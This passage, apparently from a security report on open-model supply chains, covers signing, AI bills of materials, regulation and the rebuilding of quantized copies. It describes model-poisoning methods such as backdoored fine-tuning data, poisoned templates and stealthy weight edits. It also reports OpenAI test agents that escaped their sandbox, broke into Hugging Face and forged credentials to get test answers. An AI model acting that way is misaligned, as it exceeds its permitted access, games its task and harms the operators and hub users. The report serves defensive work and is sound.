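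A signature ties the hashes to a publisher. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual first step, in which the publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the results in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(manifest))

The user's software recomputes the hash of each file, compares it with the manifest, and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature s matches the manifest. Verification fails if any listed file has changed.

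The user also has to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, a free signing system for open-source software, links keys to accounts that people already have. The publisher logs in, Sigstore confirms the account, and the signature goes into a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. Publishers who watch the log can notice signatures made in their name by someone else. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to state which identity they expect. This is essential because a criminal can produce a valid signature under their own name.

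An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file, such as "we fine-tuned this checkpoint from Tern with this script". The signature shows who made the statement, but the statement can still be false.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) proposes using Sigstore for open models. Publishers would sign their models, which would expose a later replacement, and would also be able to prove certain properties of their training datasets. The second idea is more ambitious because it covers the data used to make the model, not just the finished file. But someone still has to know which property to ask about, and nobody can currently state "contains no poison" precisely.

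*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for model signatures, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format works with Sigstore identities and with ordinary keys. A signature shows that a model's files match what somebody signed. If an intruder altered the weights before the developers signed them, the check would still pass, so Google (2025) slightly overstated the guarantee when it said that signatures let users verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers".

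### How far signing has spread

Model signing was in limited use by late 2026. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that it worked with Kaggle, Google's hub, on building signing into the publishing process. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) issued guidance that sorts signing practices into levels of maturity. There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face, the source of most of the models in the earlier cases.

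Few users check the signatures that exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models, but users still had to check the signatures manually when downloading. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, can check a model before the program that uses it starts. An administrator has to install the add-on and label the programs it should cover, so it doesn't check models that developers download to their laptops.

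Some signatures also cover only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes deployments where the weights are signed but templates and other settings are not, because people often edit them. An attacker can then add a poisoned template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would prevent this attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

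### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. An AI bill of materials describes a model and may include its version and hash, base model, training datasets, training software, licences and test results. The two main formats are SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX's ML-BOM. Both are machine-readable, so if a warning about Tern appeared, a tool could search thousands of these lists for models derived from it.

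A model's publisher usually writes its bill of materials, sometimes with a tool that copies entries from the model's hub page. If the page lists the wrong base model, the bill of materials will too. Ajibode and colleagues report that adoption of these lists is low, and cite earlier work that found them hard to produce or audit because necessary information is missing. In their survey, 48.8% of publishers considered disclosure of the base model critical when choosing a model, about twice the share among users. Users may therefore put little pressure on publishers to disclose it.

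Even a complete bill of materials is too coarse to expose a backdoor. One for Tern-Java could name the consultancy's dataset and give its hash, but it wouldn't show that a contractor had written 1,000 of the examples to plant a trigger. It would still show which dataset to examine if Tern-Java misbehaved.

### What the law asks for

Two European laws require some of this record-keeping. One is the EU AI Act, whose Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. All developers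 must publish the summary, but it describes the main sources, so it would not reveal a few hundred poisoned web pages.

Someone who modifies a model can take on these duties too. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The consultancy would never come close to that threshold, but Cursor probably passed it with Composer 2.

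From 11 December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to draw up a software bill of materials. It must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, but manufacturers needn't publish it. The Act does not specifically mention model weights, so it is unclear whether a model inside a product belongs on the list. A model that only helped to write the product presumably doesn't, so the insurer could comply fully and have no record of Tern-Java.

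The main US guidance on this point is voluntary. NIST's 2024 profile of secure development practices for generative AI recommends that developers provide hashes or signatures for their models and track the provenance of models and their derivatives. None of these three documents requires an open-weight publisher to sign its weights.

### A signed base model and an unsigned copy

Suppose the laboratory signs Tern, the consultancy publishes Tern-Java without a signature, and the volunteer uploads a 4-bit copy. The insurer can't use the laboratory's signature to check that copy, because fine-tuning and quantization have both changed the files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a fine-tuned model needs a new signature for this reason.

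The insurer might have a hash from an earlier download, or the volunteer might sign the copy. Someone could also rebuild the copy by quantizing Tern-Java again and comparing the result. These checks catch different substitutions:

| What happens | Insurer's saved hash | Laboratory's signature on Tern | Volunteer's signature on the copy | Exact rebuild from Tern-Java |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
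| An intruder replaces Tern before the consultancy downloads it | Missed | Caught, if the consultancy checks | Missed | Missed |
| The consultancy plants a backdoor in Tern-Java | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The volunteer alters the weights before the first upload | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The volunteer alters the chat template before the first upload | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only by comparing templates too |
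| A thief later swaps the volunteer's file | Caught | Missed | Caught, unless the thief can sign as the volunteer | Caught |

No check in the table catches the consultancy's backdoor, and a signature from the consultancy wouldn't either. It would confirm that the poisoned files are the ones the consultancy meant to publish. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about a dishonest volunteer, who "signs its own backdoored Q just as validly", where Q is the quantized file. The signature would still be useful after an incident, because the volunteer couldn't easily deny having published the file.

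### Why rebuilding a quantized copy usually fails

A rebuild is the only check in the table that tests what the volunteer did to the weights. Liu and Tsai write the process as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where W is the full-precision weights, θ is the recipe for how precisely to store each part, C is calibration data that shows which weights matter most, M is the tokenizer, template and other metadata, and E is the environment, meaning the exact software, compiler and processor. Anyone with all of these should be able to produce the same file.

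Researchers examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. By a generous count, the weights and any calibration data were available for 148. Nineteen model cards listed the version of llama.cpp used for quantization. None included the full environment, so no repository had enough information for a rebuild under the researchers' rules. For comparison, over 96% of packages in one version of the Linux distribution Debian are identical when built twice.

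The environment matters because computers round. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78. It gets 0 if it rounds the product to 1.78 before subtracting, and 0.0035 if it rounds only at the end. Some compilers combine the multiplication and subtraction into one step, and others don't. During quantization, a difference this small can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

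Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one. When they added the recipe, read from the published file, and controlled the rounding, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an Arm processor. So the zero reflects poor records, not the impossibility of rebuilding. One compiler setting removed most of the differences between machines with no measurable loss of quality, but llama.cpp had not made it the default by September 2026.

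A rebuild that nearly matches the original model doesn't rule out tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could make about two million small, evenly spread changes without exceeding the differences that honest rebuilds produce. Smaller, carefully chosen changes can have a larger effect. By slightly altering the numbers for a single token, researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all three of their statistical tests missed the change. The attack worked on two of three prompts.

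Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If an attacker changes m of N blocks and a checker rebuilds k of them, the chance of catching the change is at most km/N. If one block in a file of a million has changed, rebuilding 10,000 blocks would catch it 1% of the time.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders could then publish their results in a public log, and ordinary users would only have to look them up. For the insurer, making its own quantized copy would be simpler. Neither approach protects against weights prepared to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Earlier researchers have built such models, and quantizing them honestly reproduces the attack exactly.

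### When the hub itself is breached

Most of these checks matter more if the hub can't be trusted to serve the files that publishers uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards. They used an unknown flaw in a package server to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the tasks, and tried to get them.

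The agents got in through the hub's system for processing datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the breach to a malicious dataset that exploited a code loader and a template, much the same weak points that criminals used against the hub's users that autumn. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

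No public account reports a changed model. On 16 July Hugging Face said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, whereas it had "verified clean" its own container images and software packages. Later that month it published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company says that the agents read five customer datasets, apparently related to the hacking tasks, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. It based these findings on about 17,600 recovered actions, some of which had reached the systems that manage its source code.

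Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't show that the agents were unable to publish one. That seems right, though it is somewhat reassuring that the agents apparently wanted test answers, which altering other people's models wouldn't have helped them get. An intruder with the same access who wanted to spread a backdoor would have had good reason to try altering those models.

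Signatures would help against that intruder if publishers signed their models outside the hub. Someone who controlled the hub could replace Tern's weights but couldn't sign the new files as the laboratory. The insurer's software would have to reject unsigned models, because otherwise the intruder could delete the signature. It would also have to get the laboratory's signing identity from somewhere other than the hub, and check that the version is the expected one, since an old version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature. If the hub signed on publishers' behalf, an intruder might be able to make it sign the replacement.

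A signature protects a model only while the signing key stays secret. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents also found exposed login credentials that let them write to some users' Hugging Face accounts. A separate signing key would limit what a thief could do with such credentials. But during the same weeks, the agents stole a signing key from the package server inside OpenAI's network and used it to forge administrator credentials. A laboratory that kept its model-signing key on a similar server could have it stolen in the same way.

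Signed manifests would also have let anyone check the stored models independently after the incident. Instead, users had to rely on Hugging Face's account of its own investigation, though a team that had saved its model's hash in June could check that one file.

### Publishing enough to retrain the model

A laboratory could go further and publish Tern's training data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders could then examine how it made the weights, and in principle make them again. A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

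operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Suppose Tern has 7 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The training took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. A data-centre GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 117,000 hours to repeat it, which costs around $230,000 at $2 an hour. Most software teams couldn't afford that, but a government or a group of large customers could. If the consultancy then fine-tuned Tern on 50 million tokens, repeating that step would take about an hour and a half and cost a few dollars, not counting the work of setting it up. The insurer could reasonably ask the consultancy for the data and rerun the fine-tuning itself.

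A retrained model probably wouldn't match the original exactly. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the order can vary between machines or runs. Liu and Tsai saw this effect in a much smaller task, recomputing one model's calibration data from the same text. None of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow. Developers can force a fixed order, but others then need matching hardware and software to reproduce the model, and training may be slower.

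Unless the retrained model exactly matches the consultancy's, comparing hashes is useless, and comparing behaviour can miss a backdoor because nobody knows its trigger. The insurer could avoid the comparison by using its own retrained Tern-Java instead of the consultancy's. That would remove anything the consultancy had added to the weights outside the declared training, but retraining on the same data would reproduce any backdoor that came from it.

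For detecting data poisoning, reading the training data is more useful than rerunning the training. An investigator who suspected the HStopPC attack could search the data for that name and find the examples that paired it with ECB, which is far easier than finding the rule in the weights. The search is much harder without a particular attack in mind, because poison like that of Hu and colleagues can be a tiny share of the data and read like ordinary text. Some laboratories also can't publish their data because it is confidential or belongs to someone else.

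### What a small team can do now

The insurer can complete the most useful steps in an afternoon. When it downloads a model, it should pin the revision, compute the SHA-256 hash of every file, including the template and tokenizer, and save the hashes outside the hub. If the hub is later breached, or a new server downloads the model again, the insurer can compare the new hashes with the saved ones to see whether any file has changed. If the publisher signs the model, the insurer should check the signature against an identity listed on the publisher's own website.

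A software team should choose Safetensors or GGUF files over pickle and leave trust_remote_code off. It should also keep its own copy of the files, since a hash can't bring back a model that the publisher has deleted. These steps don't replace a sandbox for an agent, because the first download may already be bad.

The record of the model's lineage should state how the insurer knows each fact. If it made its own quantized copy of Tern-Java, the record might look like this:

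| Stage | What the record says | How the insurer knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tern | Published by the laboratory, with revision and hashes | Checked the laboratory's signature |
| Tern-Java | Fine-tuned from Tern by the consultancy | The consultancy says so, and a comparison of the weights supports it |
| Fine-tuning data | Java examples, some written by a contractor | The consultancy says so, and the insurer hasn't seen them |
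| 4-bit copy | Made from Tern-Java, with the llama.cpp version, recipe, calibration file and compiler settings | Made it in-house and saved the log |

The third row is the weakest, so that is where the insurer should press the consultancy for more.
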